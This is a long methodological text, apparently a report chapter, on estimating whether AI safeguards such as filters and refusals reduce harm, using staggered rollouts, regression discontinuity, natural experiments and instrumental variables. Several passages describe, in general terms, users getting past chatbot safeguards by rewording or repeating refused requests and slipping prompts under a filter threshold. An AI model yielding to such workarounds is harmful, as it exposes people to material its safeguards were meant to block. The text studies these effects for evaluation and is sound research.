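The late region's drop of 4 was also a drop of 8%. If the trends were parallel in percentage terms, the early region's rate would have fallen to 40 × 0.92 = 36.8 without the filter, and the filter prevented 6.8 events per 100,000 conversations instead of 6. The choice of scale matters more when the regions start further apart. If the late region had gone from 100 to 80, an equal drop of 20 would have taken the early region's rate to 20 without the filter, so its actual rate of 30 would make the filter look harmful. The filter would instead appear to have prevented 2 events per 100,000 conversations if we assumed an equal drop of 20%, which would have taken the early region's rate to 32.

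Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, work out when the parallel trends assumption does not depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Essentially, the treatment must be as good as random, or the distribution of untreated outcomes must be stable over time, or the population must be a mixture of one group that meets the first condition and another that meets the second. None of these is likely if a company chooses where to start the rollout and harm is already changing.

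Sometimes the data rule out a scale. If the late region had gone from 100 to 50, an equal drop would have taken the early region from 40 to −10, which is impossible for a count. Roth and Sant'Anna base a formal test on this idea and apply it to American minimum-wage data from 2007 to 2015. Parallel trends across the whole wage distribution would have meant that a negative number of people earned about $5 to $7 an hour. For AI harm, percentages are more natural if the background trend comes from better models that prevent a similar share of bad replies everywhere. An analyst who isn't sure should report the results in both absolute numbers and percentages.

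If each region had 10 million conversations in each period, the margin of error on the −6 would be about 2.5 either way. The true margin is larger, because this calculation leaves out events that affect a whole region, such as an exam season or a widely reported suicide. Adding regions would reduce the uncertainty from these events, but adding conversations within the same regions would not. With one region on each side, we can't distinguish the filter's effect from that of a local event that happened at the same time.

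### Why the usual regression can get the sign wrong

Most rollouts have more than two launch dates. Researchers have usually analysed them with a two-way fixed-effects regression, which gives each region and each month its own baseline:

harm rate = region baseline + month baseline + β × (1 if the region has the filter, otherwise 0) + error

The coefficient β is meant to estimate the filter's effect, but it can be badly wrong if that effect grows over time. Suppose that without the filter, the harm rate in both regions would have stayed at 50 events per 100,000 conversations, and that the filter prevents 5 of those events in its first month and 20 in its second because the company keeps improving it.

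| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region, filter from month 2 | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Late region, filter from month 3 | 50 | 50 | 45 |

The filter's average effect over the three region-months when it was on is −10. The regression estimates it at +2.5, which wrongly suggests that the filter caused harm.

The regression averages two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, the early region's rate fell by 5 and the late region's didn't change, which gives the correct −5. Between months 2 and 3, the late region's rate fell by 5, but the early region was now the control group, and its rate fell by 15 because its filter was improving. That comparison gives −5 − (−15) = +10, so the average is +2.5. If the effect had stayed at −5, both comparisons would have given −5.

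Goodman-Bacon (2018) proved in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* that the regression estimate is always a weighted average of two-group comparisons like these. The weights depend on the size of each group and when it started treatment. In a reanalysis of American divorce reforms, the regression estimate was that allowing one spouse to end a marriage prevented about 3 suicides per million women, while the average effect was closer to 5. The estimate was too low because the regression used states that had reformed early as controls for later ones while the benefits in the early states were still growing.

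Goodman-Bacon's remedy is to diagnose the problem with software that lists every two-group comparison and its weight, so the analyst can see how much of the estimate relies on controls that already had the treatment. With ten launch dates and one group that never gets the filter, there are 100 comparisons. Goodman-Bacon's plain-language guide, *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (2019), suggests averaging only the comparisons with untreated controls. In the example above, this gives the correct estimate of −5 for the filter's first month.

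Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the bad comparisons from the start. They estimate a separate effect for each launch group g in each month t:

effect(g, t) = change in group g from the month before its launch to month t − change over the same months in groups still waiting in month t

For the early region in month 2, this gives −5. It gives no estimate for month 3, because no region is still waiting and a general improvement would look the same as a better filter. If a third region waits until month 4 and stays at 50, the method correctly estimates −20 for the early region in month 3 and −5 for the late region.

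The analyst still has to decide how to average these effects. Weighting them by the number of conversations shows how much harm the filter prevented in total, while grouping them by months since launch shows that it improved with time. The comparison ends when the last group gets the filter, so a company that wants to learn about slow effects has to withhold the filter from at least one group for longer.

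### Checking the months before launch

Researchers usually present their results as an event-study plot, which shows the estimated effect for each month before and after launch. The points before launch should be close to zero. If they slope downwards, harm in the early region was already falling relative to the late one, and the filter's apparent effect may be a continuation of that trend.

Flat points are reassuring, but they don't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel. Roth and colleagues repeat a joke example in which a careless analyst concludes that bar mitzvahs make boys taller, because the heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge.

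The test can also miss a real difference in trends. Suppose the early region's rate is falling by 1 event per 100,000 conversations per month relative to the late region's. Over the six months after launch, the filter would appear to prevent an average of 3.5 events per 100,000 conversations even if it did nothing. According to Roth and colleagues, in a simple case, a drift that the test would catch only half the time also produces a false "significant" effect half the time, instead of the usual 5%. In simulations with 1,000 units, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that the test missed a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period 37% of the time. Keeping only the studies that pass the test doesn't solve the problem, because in some of them random noise has hidden the drift, and the same noise distorts the estimate after launch.

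Asking how large a divergence would explain the result is more informative. If the two regions never diverged by more than 2 before launch, they would have to diverge by at least three times as much afterwards to produce a false effect of −6. A proper calculation would also allow for uncertainty in both numbers. Whether such a large divergence is plausible depends on what else happened at the time.

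### What goes wrong with AI launches

Companies have good reason to launch a safeguard first where harm is worst. This doesn't bias the estimate if the region is always worse, but it does if the company is reacting to a bad month. Suppose a region's rate of harm jumps from its usual 40 to 55 when a trick for getting around the chatbot's rules goes viral. The company launches its filter there, and the rate returns to 40 as the fad passes. If the rate in a region still waiting for the filter stays at 50 throughout, the estimated effect is −15, even though the filter did nothing.

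Picking a control region with the same recent rate can make this worse. A waiting region at 55 might normally be at 60 and have just had a good month. When it returns to 60, the false benefit grows to 20. A longer period before launch gives a better baseline, particularly if the analyst leaves out the month that prompted the launch.

Companies can change a model without telling users or outside researchers. An update that reaches both regions at once cancels out only if they are compared on the right scale. Suppose the filter has no effect, but an update cuts harm by 20% everywhere, lowering the early region's rate from 40 to 32 and the late region's from 50 to 40. Difference-in-differences would give the filter an effect of +2, while comparing percentage changes would correctly give zero. If the update reaches only the early region, along with the filter, no calculation can separate their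 effects. The company should record the model version for every conversation and compare regions only while both use the same version.

**Users can move between regions** by travelling, or appear to by using software that hides their location. If 10% of the late region's conversations already had the filter, the estimate would shrink from −6 to −5.4. This interference can also exaggerate the filter's effect, if abusers move from the early region to the late one.

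Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, did not launch everywhere at once. Americans got them in May 2024 and users in other countries in August. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) estimates their effect on Reddit by comparing ordinary communities with ones marked "not safe for work". The main analysis uses the August date, although many Reddit users are American and had already had the feature for three months. It finds a 12.0% increase in daily comments, and using the May date instead gives 10.1%. Both dates lead to the same conclusion, but they might not have if the effect were weaker.

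A staggered rollout is most misleading when the safeguard arrives with a better way of finding harm. In the original example, suppose the company initially detects half of all severe events in both regions. The filter comes with a new classifier that detects 80% of them, and the late region has neither the filter nor the classifier.

| Per 100,000 conversations | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
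| Early region, actual events | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Early region, recorded events | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Late region, actual events | 50 | 46 | −4 |
| Late region, recorded events | 25 | 23 | −2 |

The recorded events give an estimate of 4 − (−2) = +6, when the true effect is −6. An event-study plot wouldn't reveal the error, because it would show flat points before launch and a jump at launch, just as it would for a filter that really caused harm.

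The company can fix this by running the new classifier in both regions throughout, with blocking turned off in the late one. If the classifier detects 80% of events, recorded events would fall from 32 to 24 in the early region and from 40 to 36.8 in the late one. The estimate would be −4.8, and dividing by 0.8 gives the true −6. If the company has stored old conversations, it can run the classifier on those too.

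Software security offers a real example of a new detection method raising a count. In Project Glasswing, large software vendors used an advanced AI model to search their products for flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares them with Chinese firms and finds that the vendors' published vulnerabilities rose by about 120%, or 36 extra per firm per month. The AI probably found flaws that were already there, and publishing them is usually a step towards fixing them. A reader who treated published vulnerabilities as a measure of insecurity would instead conclude that the vendors' software had become more than twice as dangerous.

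### What real rollouts have measured

The best-known staggered rollout of an AI tool took place at a large American company that sells business software. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers there, some of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Most of the rollout took place in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, and the average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October to 70% in January. Members of the same team started at different times because each worker needed a three-hour training session and only two people ran the sessions.

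When the researchers adjusted only for month and location, workers with the assistant resolved about 24% more problems per hour than those without it. When they compared each worker with their own earlier performance and adjusted for experience, the estimate fell to 15%. So more than a third of the first estimate came from differences between the workers. Those who eventually got the assistant had resolved 2.0 problems per hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it.

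Managers decided who got the assistant first, which could still bias the result if they chose workers who were about to improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the date when the first member of each worker's team got access, and found a larger effect on problems resolved per hour. The newer estimators also agreed with the ordinary regression. That isn't surprising, since the effect stopped growing after the second month and most of the workers never got the assistant, so they could serve as controls.

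The study measured productivity and service quality, not safety. Customer satisfaction didn't change noticeably, and the most skilled workers' conversations became slightly worse. Nobody checked whether the assistant led workers to give customers harmful advice.

More recent studies use similar designs, but their outcomes are also some way from safety:

- Change.org launched an AI writing tool for petitions in some countries before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares the United States, Britain and Canada with Australia. The language of petitions changed, but they did no better. With a single control country, a local event in Australia could have affected every comparison.
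- *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows software developers who started using AI in different months and counts the code changes they submitted. The developers could partly choose when to start, and someone who adopts AI at the beginning of a busy project would have submitted more code anyway.
- *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) comes closest to a safety outcome. It finds that open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor worked faster in the short term, but that their code became more complex in the long term. The researchers used data from before adoption to predict how each project would have developed without the tool. Complex code can hide security flaws, but complexity isn't itself a harm.

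None of these studies estimates whether a safeguard reduced harm to users. To do that, researchers would need launch dates and consistent harm records for each region, which usually only the company has.

### When everyone gets the safeguard on the same day

If no group is waiting, an analyst can use an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend past the launch date:

harm rate = a + b × month + c × (1 after launch, otherwise 0) + d × (months since launch) + error

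Here a and b describe the old trend, c is the sudden change at launch, and d is the change in slope afterwards. In the first section's example, the rate fell from 50 to 45 to 40 before launch and then to 38. A straight line projects 35 after launch, so c is +3, while a constant percentage decline projects about 36, so c is about +2. Three months are far too few to choose between the two. Even a longer series contains less information than it seems to, because neighbouring months tend to resemble each other.

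The bigger weakness is that the estimated effect includes the effect of anything else that changed at launch, such as a model update or a change in detection. Checking a kind of harm that the safeguard shouldn't affect helps reveal this problem. If self-harm and fraud both drop on the day a self-harm filter goes live, the filter probably didn't cause either drop.

A synthetic control compares a service with a weighted mix of other services that matched it before launch. Suppose chatbot A gets a filter after month 3, and chatbots B and C don't. The analyst looks for a weighted mix of B and C that matched A through month 3, then checks whether A diverges from that mix afterward.

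| Severe events per 100,000 conversations | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 38 | 36 | 29 |
| Chatbot B | 50 | 46 | 42 | 38 |
| Chatbot C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| Half B, half C | 40 | 38 | 36 | 35 |

The average of B and C matches A exactly for three months, although neither resembles A on its own. The average is then 35 when A is 29, so the estimated effect is −6.

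With enough services to choose from, some mix will match three months of data by luck, so a convincing match needs a much longer history. As a check, the analyst can pretend that each of the other services got the filter and measure the resulting gap. If A's gap is the largest of ten, that is fairly good evidence that the filter had an effect.

Services with comparable data are harder to find. Two AI companies are unlikely to define severe events in the same way or look for them equally hard, and rivals often release new models. A company may do better comparing its own products, such as its consumer app and a business version that doesn't have the filter yet.

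### Drawing lots for the launch order

A staggered rollout is strongest when the company randomises the launch order. Harm trends then can't influence the order, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that they would have been parallel without the launch. Choosing between absolute and percentage changes also no longer introduces bias. According to *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021), a family of estimators is unbiased under this design, each for its own average of the effects, as long as nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation of the launch.

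Random order also lets an analyst calculate how likely the result would be by chance. Suppose a company has ten regions and draws five to go first. There are 252 possible draws, and the analyst recalculates the estimate as if each had been the real one. If the real draw shows the largest reduction, the probability of that happening with a useless filter is 1 in 252, or 0.4%. With only two regions there are two possible draws, so a useless filter would appear to work half the time.

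The draw doesn't correct for new detection, or for a model update that arrives along with the filter.

The customer-support firm, with only two trainers, could have assigned the training sessions by lottery without delaying the rollout. A company that worries about making dangerous regions wait could group regions by risk and draw lots within each group. Or it could launch the filter in the most dangerous regions immediately and draw lots among the rest, but then it wouldn't get a randomised estimate for the regions where the filter matters most.

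## What can natural experiments show?

In a natural experiment, chance or an outside event, rather than a researcher, assigns the treatment almost at random. A chatbot may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, a filter may block one message and pass another with nearly the same score, and a regulator may suddenly cut off a whole country's access. Researchers can use such events to estimate the effect of a refusal, a filter or a ban, though mostly for borderline cases or over short periods. So far, the published studies of chatbots measure whether people keep chatting, how much code they write and how upset they sound online, but none shows whether a safeguard prevented harm.

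### When the model flips the coin

A chatbot picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse one person's borderline request and answer the same request from someone else. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses this randomness to estimate from old chat logs whether refusals drive users away. Simply comparing refused and answered conversations would be misleading, because models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who make those requests tend to leave early anyway.

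The logs come from two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Kireyev keeps the conversations whose first message a moderation tool rated at least slightly risky, then records whether the model refused that message and whether the user wrote again. Software also converts each message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for similar messages. Kireyev estimates the average effect of a refusal on the conversations in which the model refused.

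The simplest way to estimate the effect of a refusal is matching, which pairs each refused request with an answered one that has nearly the same embedding and risk score. In ten conversations, a version of GPT-4 received the same request, word for word, for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and answered once.

Matching discards most of the log, so Kireyev's main results come from a "doubly robust" estimator, which can use every conversation.

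| | Mild requests | Severe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusals | 100 | 600 |
| Users who continue after an answer | 60% | 30% |
| Users who continue after a refusal | 50% | 20% |

A refusal lowers the chance that the user continues by 10 percentage points in both columns. Over the whole log, 24.3% of users continue after a refusal and 50.8% after an answer. This gap of 26.5 points is larger because most refusals involve severe requests. The estimator corrects for this by using the content X of the request to predict m(X), the chance that the user continues after an answer, and e(X), the chance that the model refuses.

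effect = (1/n) × [sum over refused conversations of (Y − m(X)) − sum over answered conversations of w(X) × (Y − m(X))]

Here n is the number of refused conversations, Y is 1 if the user continues and 0 otherwise, and the weight w(X) is e(X) / (1 − e(X)). The weights make the answered conversations resemble the refused ones. In the example, each answered mild request counts as a ninth of a conversation and each answered severe one as one and a half, which gives the same mix of 100 mild and 600 severe. (Kireyev's main text prints the version for the average over all conversations, but the worked example in the appendix uses this one.)

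The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two predictions has to be right. If m(X) is wrongly set to 40% for every request, the correct weights still give an estimate of −10 points. If e(X) is wrongly set to 35% for every request, the correct m(X) still gives −10. If both are wrong, the formula gives the misleading −26.5.

As with any adjustment, the result is right only if, among requests with the same embedding and risk score, nothing else influences both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues. The model must also have some chance of refusing and some chance of answering every kind of request.

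### What refusals cost

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset. Thirteen had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate, and in seven of those a refusal significantly reduced the chance that the user continued.

| Model | Effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
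| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, risky traffic | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

The other six estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one of these, for the open model Koala-13b, adjustment reduced the raw gap between refused and answered conversations from 21 points to 3. The two results for GPT-4o come from the same version of the model, so the effect of a refusal depends partly on the user.

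Calling these estimates "reasonably precise" is generous. Kireyev required a confidence interval no wider than 12 points, but calculated its width as if every conversation came from a different person. The intervals above account for repeat users where they can be identified in the data. With these intervals, four of the 13 effects would fail the test, including the two largest in the table.

Only GPT-3.5 had a sizeable positive estimate. Its users were an estimated 8.2 points more likely to continue after a refusal, with an interval from −5.9 to +22.2. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users. Of the messages they sent after a refusal, 41% were empty, which makes the model try again and often produces the content it had just refused. Of the non-empty messages, 78% repeated the request or tried to trick the model into answering. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users,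 the estimate in the matched data fell from +7.0 to +1.9.

Continuing a conversation therefore doesn't show that the user was satisfied, and leaving one doesn't show that a refusal prevented harm. The method counts a user who gives up on a bomb recipe the same as one who gives up on a legitimate question about medication. A user can also leave a conversation without leaving the service. In one matched pair, the same user sent nearly the same message twice in a month, abandoned the conversation in which the model refused, and continued the other. The method treats this as a drawback of refusal, though the user may have opened a new chat and tried again.

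The logs run from April 2023 to July 2025, and the newest model in them is GPT-4.1 mini, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. The method may also work less well on systems such as Claude Fable 5, where separate classifiers screen the prompts. If a classifier treats the same prompt the same way every time, there is no random variation to study.

### How random is it?

For most of the OpenAI models, refusals across the whole log are far from random. Given one refused and one answered request, Kireyev's software can identify the refused one from content alone about 90% of the time. The method can still be valid, because it needs randomness only among similar requests, but there are fewer informative cases than one would expect from the size of the log. The strictest models are the hardest to study this way. Llama-2-13b-chat, for example, refused 68% of risky requests, so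 predictably that Kireyev couldn't get a precise estimate.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts repeatedly to four small open models to test directly how often chance changes the outcome. At a temperature of 1.0, the setting in the WildChat logs, between 13% and 24% of prompts got different results across five attempts. Some of these differences were between a refusal and a partial answer, and others were mistakes by the AI judge that labelled the replies.

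The unstable prompts were mostly borderline. Larsen looked more closely at one model and found that 89% of requests about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Researchers using sampling as a natural experiment would therefore learn a lot about refusals of copyright requests, but perhaps nothing about refusals of self-harm requests.

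Near-identical requests can also differ in ways that matter. One of Kireyev's pairs matches a request for something "bad" to say when cursing at neighbours with a request for something "harmful" to say when destroying someone's house. Their embeddings are very similar, but a model could easily respond to them differently, and different sorts of people might type them. Kireyev calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result, but this calculation can't show whether such a factor exists.

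Matching on wording, even identical wording, doesn't control for the user's history. In the three largest datasets, both members of 77% to 84% of the matched pairs came from the same internet address, presumably often because one person was trying again. A second attempt isn't comparable to a first, because the user already knows how the first one turned out. Pairing only different users changed the matched estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo from −11.9 to −27.6, and for the January 2024 version from −3.8 to −10.1. Those pairs were less alike in wording, so neither set is clearly better. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure for these models, but its size doesn't.

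A company could remove much of the doubt by sending each logged request to the same model 100 times, with the same conversation history and settings, and counting the refusals. If the model refuses 60 times, e(X), the chance of refusal, is about 60%, and nobody has to predict it from an embedding. For the *Encanto* request, Kireyev's software put that chance at 50% to 56%, although the model had refused nine times out of ten. That gives the one answered copy a weight of about 1, when it should perhaps have been 9. Replaying requests would turn the log into something close to a lottery with known odds, as long as the company still has the old model.

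The same randomness affects AI agents. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines 515 cases in which a model attempted the same task three times, succeeding at least once and failing at least once. Differences in the model's ability or the task's difficulty can't explain why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Finding which step caused the failure is harder, because an early mistake could both lead the agent down an unusual path and cause it to fail.

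### What a safety version would need

To learn whether refusals prevent harm, a company would need to record harm in the same way after refusals and answers. Conversation logs alone aren't enough, because refusals change how much people write. Suppose 40% of users continue after an answer and 25% after a refusal, and 10% of those who continue in each group mention hurting themselves. Mentions of self-harm will then appear in 4% of answered conversations and 2.5% of refused ones. Refusals would appear to prevent more than a third of the harm, even if they only made people stop talking about it.

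The outcome therefore has to come from outside the conversation, for instance from a follow-up survey or, with consent, from health records. The company would also need to:

- keep the full text of each conversation, including its own hidden instructions to the model;
- record the model version and temperature;
- recognise the same user across conversations, so that a second attempt doesn't pass for a new case;
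- find out whether users got the refused material somewhere else.

Natural experiments can also be too small to detect rare harms. Kireyev's largest dataset has 5,943 refused conversations, so a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 would probably not occur in it.

### Just above and just below the line

A filter that involves no randomness can still create a natural experiment if it uses a cut-off. Suppose a company blocks every prompt that a classifier scores at 0.80 or higher. A prompt at 0.801 is hardly more dangerous than one at 0.799, but the filter blocks only the first. If 3.8% of users whose prompts scored just above the cut-off send a clearly harmful request in the following week, compared with 5.0% of those just below it, blocking seems to have reduced the risk by 1.2 percentage points.

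This design is called regression discontinuity. With S for the score and c for the cut-off, it estimates

E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | S = c]

which is the average effect among cases exactly at the line. The main assumption is that without the block, outcomes would change smoothly with the score. They may still rise steadily, so analysts fit a line to the data on each side and measure the gap where the two lines meet the cut-off. A wide band of scores provides more data but relies more on the shape of those lines. Nothing else may change at the same score, so the design fails if 0.80 also triggers a warning email and the analyst wants the effect of blocking alone.

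The best example comes from Facebook, where a classifier scores comments for violence and incitement. The site hides comments above one threshold and deletes those above a higher one. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. The thresholds weren't perfectly strict, because users could report comments that scored below them and other systems exempted some that scored above. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

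effect at the line = jump in the outcome / jump in the share of comments deleted

If crossing the threshold raises the share deleted from 20% to 70% and reduces later violations by 0.06 per user, deletion prevents 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12 violations per affected user.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found roughly this for first-time offenders. In the week after a deletion, these users had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than users just below the deletion threshold, who averaged 0.23. They also wrote 4.6 fewer posts and comments, against an average of 13, so part of the improvement came from posting less. A rough calculation suggests that violations per comment fell by about a quarter. Over four weeks, the reduction in commenting was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the reduction in violations remained. In short threads, other people also broke the rules less after a deletion.

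The outcome depends on Facebook's detection, so a user who learned to word threats more carefully would seem to have reformed. Because comments just below the deletion threshold were already subject to hiding, the study estimates the effect of deletion beyond that of hiding. Hiding had no significant effect at its own threshold.

Comparing users just above and just below a cut-off can mislead if users game their scores. Suppose a chatbot blocks users who score above a threshold, with 1,000 users just below it and 1,000 just above. Each group contains 300 persistent abusers, half of whom will offend again, and 700 others, of whom 10% will. Blocking has no effect, so 22% of each group will offend again. If 200 of the abusers above the threshold then reword their prompts and slip just below it, the rate becomes 15% above the threshold and about 27% below it, which makes blocking appear to reduce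 abuse.

| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent abusers | 500 | 100 |
| Others | 700 | 700 |
| Offend again | 320 (26.7%) | 120 (15%) |

Blocking now appears to cut reoffending by 11.7 points. The imbalance between 1,200 users on one side of the cutoff and 800 on the other reveals the problem, and a standard check called the McCrary test can detect it. The Facebook data passed that test and another on the weeks before each comment, when deletion couldn't yet have had an effect. Chatbots are easier to game, because users can reword a prompt until it goes through. Analysing only each user's first attempt would help.

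Age limits can work the same way. In October 2025 the companion app Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat, so researchers could compare people a month short of turning 18 with people a month past it. They would need true ages, since teenagers can lie to the app. Suppose that 60% of 17-year-olds get around the ban, every 18-year-old has access, and some harm affects 1.0% of the 17-year-olds and 1.2% of the 18-year-olds. Access differs by only 40 percentage points, so the estimated effect of access is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 percentage points. But people also gain legal rights and often leave school at about 18, and those changes could affect the harm too.

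Above all, the result applies only near the threshold. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) interprets it as the effect of moving the threshold slightly, which is useful to a company choosing between 0.80 and 0.78. It is of little use for estimating the effect on prompts that score 0.99, or on 13-year-olds. It can also miss the main benefit of a rule. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) points out that a threshold can change behaviour through incentives even when the effect at the threshold is zero. If people stop asking for dangerous material because they know a filter exists, users on both sides of the threshold are affected, so comparing them does not reveal this change.

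The design is appealing because it doesn't require experimenting on users. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020), which studied arbitrary cut-offs in Wikipedia's system for flagging suspicious edits, gives this as a reason for using it. AI companies already have the scores and thresholds, and could run the same analysis on any filter with enough traffic if they save each score as originally computed.

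### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023 until late that month. The ban was sudden and unrelated to how Italians were using the chatbot, which makes it a good natural experiment. Researchers have mostly used it to study programmers, whose public work on GitHub is timestamped.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian developers with Austrian and French ones when Italy banned ChatGPT. In the first two business days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release software. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that study with one of more than 36,000 users and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users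 became about 10% more likely to produce something in those two days, and project owners accepted more of their work. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing beginners down.

A sudden ban makes the treatment close to random, but researchers still have to choose which outcomes and users to examine. The first study's main comparison covered four measures in two groups of users, and only one of the eight results, the drop in releases, was significant. *Beyond Code* (2025) also uses the end of the ban, comparing Italy with France and Portugal. This is a useful check because an effect of losing ChatGPT should disappear when access returns.

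Many Italians found a way around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of hard-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9% over the week. Copilot, Claude and Bard were also still available. The later study argues that its estimates are therefore a lower bound on the effect of losing ChatGPT. This assumes that workarounds only reduced the number of people affected, but the first study attributed the lost output to the time people spent finding them, which is an effect of the ban and not of being without a chatbot.

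None of these studies measured safety. A researcher could compare Italian hospital admissions or fraud reports with those of neighbouring countries, but the ban lasted only a month. If a million Italians used ChatGPT and it seriously harmed 1 in 100,000 of them a month, a perfectly effective ban would have prevented ten cases, far too few to notice in national statistics.

### Outages and lost companions

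Outages are shorter still, but there are many of them. *AIDA* (2026) lists 709 disruptions at 17 AI providers. During OpenAI's outages, people created about a third fewer of the small programs that automated traders use on the Ethereum blockchain, while trading continued as usual. The study checked that simultaneous failures at cloud companies didn't explain the drop. Heavy use can cause outages, so they aren't entirely random, and some users will switch to another provider during one. Outages could help measure harms that occur within hours, such as automated scam messages, but not ones that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence.

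Studies of changes to AI companions come closest to measuring a safety outcome. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases in which a company altered or withdrew a chatbot that people had grown attached to, including OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. For 19 of them, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used an interrupted time series, with forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. Language suggesting anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes.

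The increase is plausible, but it doesn't show that individual users became more distressed. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a day, of which 2% sound distressed. A popular model disappears, and people who had never written there before add 500 posts, of which 10% sound distressed. The share rises to 4.7% even if nobody's state of mind has changed. The software that detects suicidal language was also trained on posts from a forum for suicidal people, and it could easily misclassify a post mourning a deleted companion.

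The choice of cases also makes the study more likely to find distress. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off users' access completely or had provoked a documented negative reaction. That makes sense for comparing bad disruptions with worse ones, but the average effect is probably larger than that of a typical update.

Here too, people found ways around the change. When the companion app Soulmate closed, users tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. After GPT-4o disappeared, the backlash led OpenAI to restore it temporarily for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). The people who remained without GPT-4o were therefore disproportionately non-paying users, and a study of lasting effects would have to account for this difference.

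Losing a companion is also different from never having had one. Someone distressed when a chatbot disappears may have been better or worse off for using it, and two weeks of Reddit posts can't show which. Still, half of the 30 changes were made for safety or compliance reasons, including Character.AI's restrictions on minors. A company that counts only harmful replies will record the benefit of such restrictions but miss any distress they cause, because the users it has shut out no longer appear in its logs.

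## When can an instrumental variable be trusted?

Researchers can trust an instrumental variable if it is effectively random, changes who gets a safeguard, and affects harm only through that change. They can check the second condition in the data, but they mostly have to argue for the other two from knowledge of how the system works. Several instruments that look promising for AI don't meet all three conditions.

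The method is most useful for safeguards that people choose for themselves. Suppose a chatbot offers an optional stricter filter. The people who switch it on may be struggling, or may have had an alarming conversation already, so comparing them with everyone else is misleading. The company can't force anyone to use the filter, but it can show a prompt recommending it to a random half of its users. The prompt is then the instrument. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, set out what has to be true for this to work:

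- The prompt changes how many people use the filter.
- Chance, or something as good as chance, decides who sees the prompt.
- The prompt affects harm only by changing who uses the filter. Economists call this the exclusion restriction.
- The prompt doesn't lead anyone to switch the filter off. This is the monotonicity condition.

As in an ordinary randomised test, one user's prompt also mustn't affect another user's outcome.

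### From a prompt to an effect

Suppose the prompt raises use of the filter from 10% to 30%, and harm falls from 20 to 18 events per 10,000 users. The Wald estimate divides the change in harm by the change in use:

(18 − 20) / (0.30 − 0.10) = −10 per 10,000

Only a fifth of users changed what they did. If the prompt works only through the filter, the whole reduction must have happened among them. So 2 fewer events per 10,000 users means 2 fewer among these 2,000 people, a reduction of 10 per 10,000 in that group.

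| In each group of 10,000 users | People | Harmful events without the prompt | Harmful events with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the filter either way | 1,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Use it only if prompted | 2,000 | 5 | 3 |
| Don't use it either way | 7,000 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 10,000 | 20 | 18 |

The company can't tell which unprompted users would have responded to a prompt, but it can still fill in the table. In the unprompted half, the 1,000 people who used the filter anyway had 4 harmful events, and in the prompted half, the 7,000 who ignored the prompt had 11. Because chance decided who saw the prompt, each group should be about the same size in the other half, with about the same number of harmful events. Subtracting both groups from each half's totals gives the middle row.

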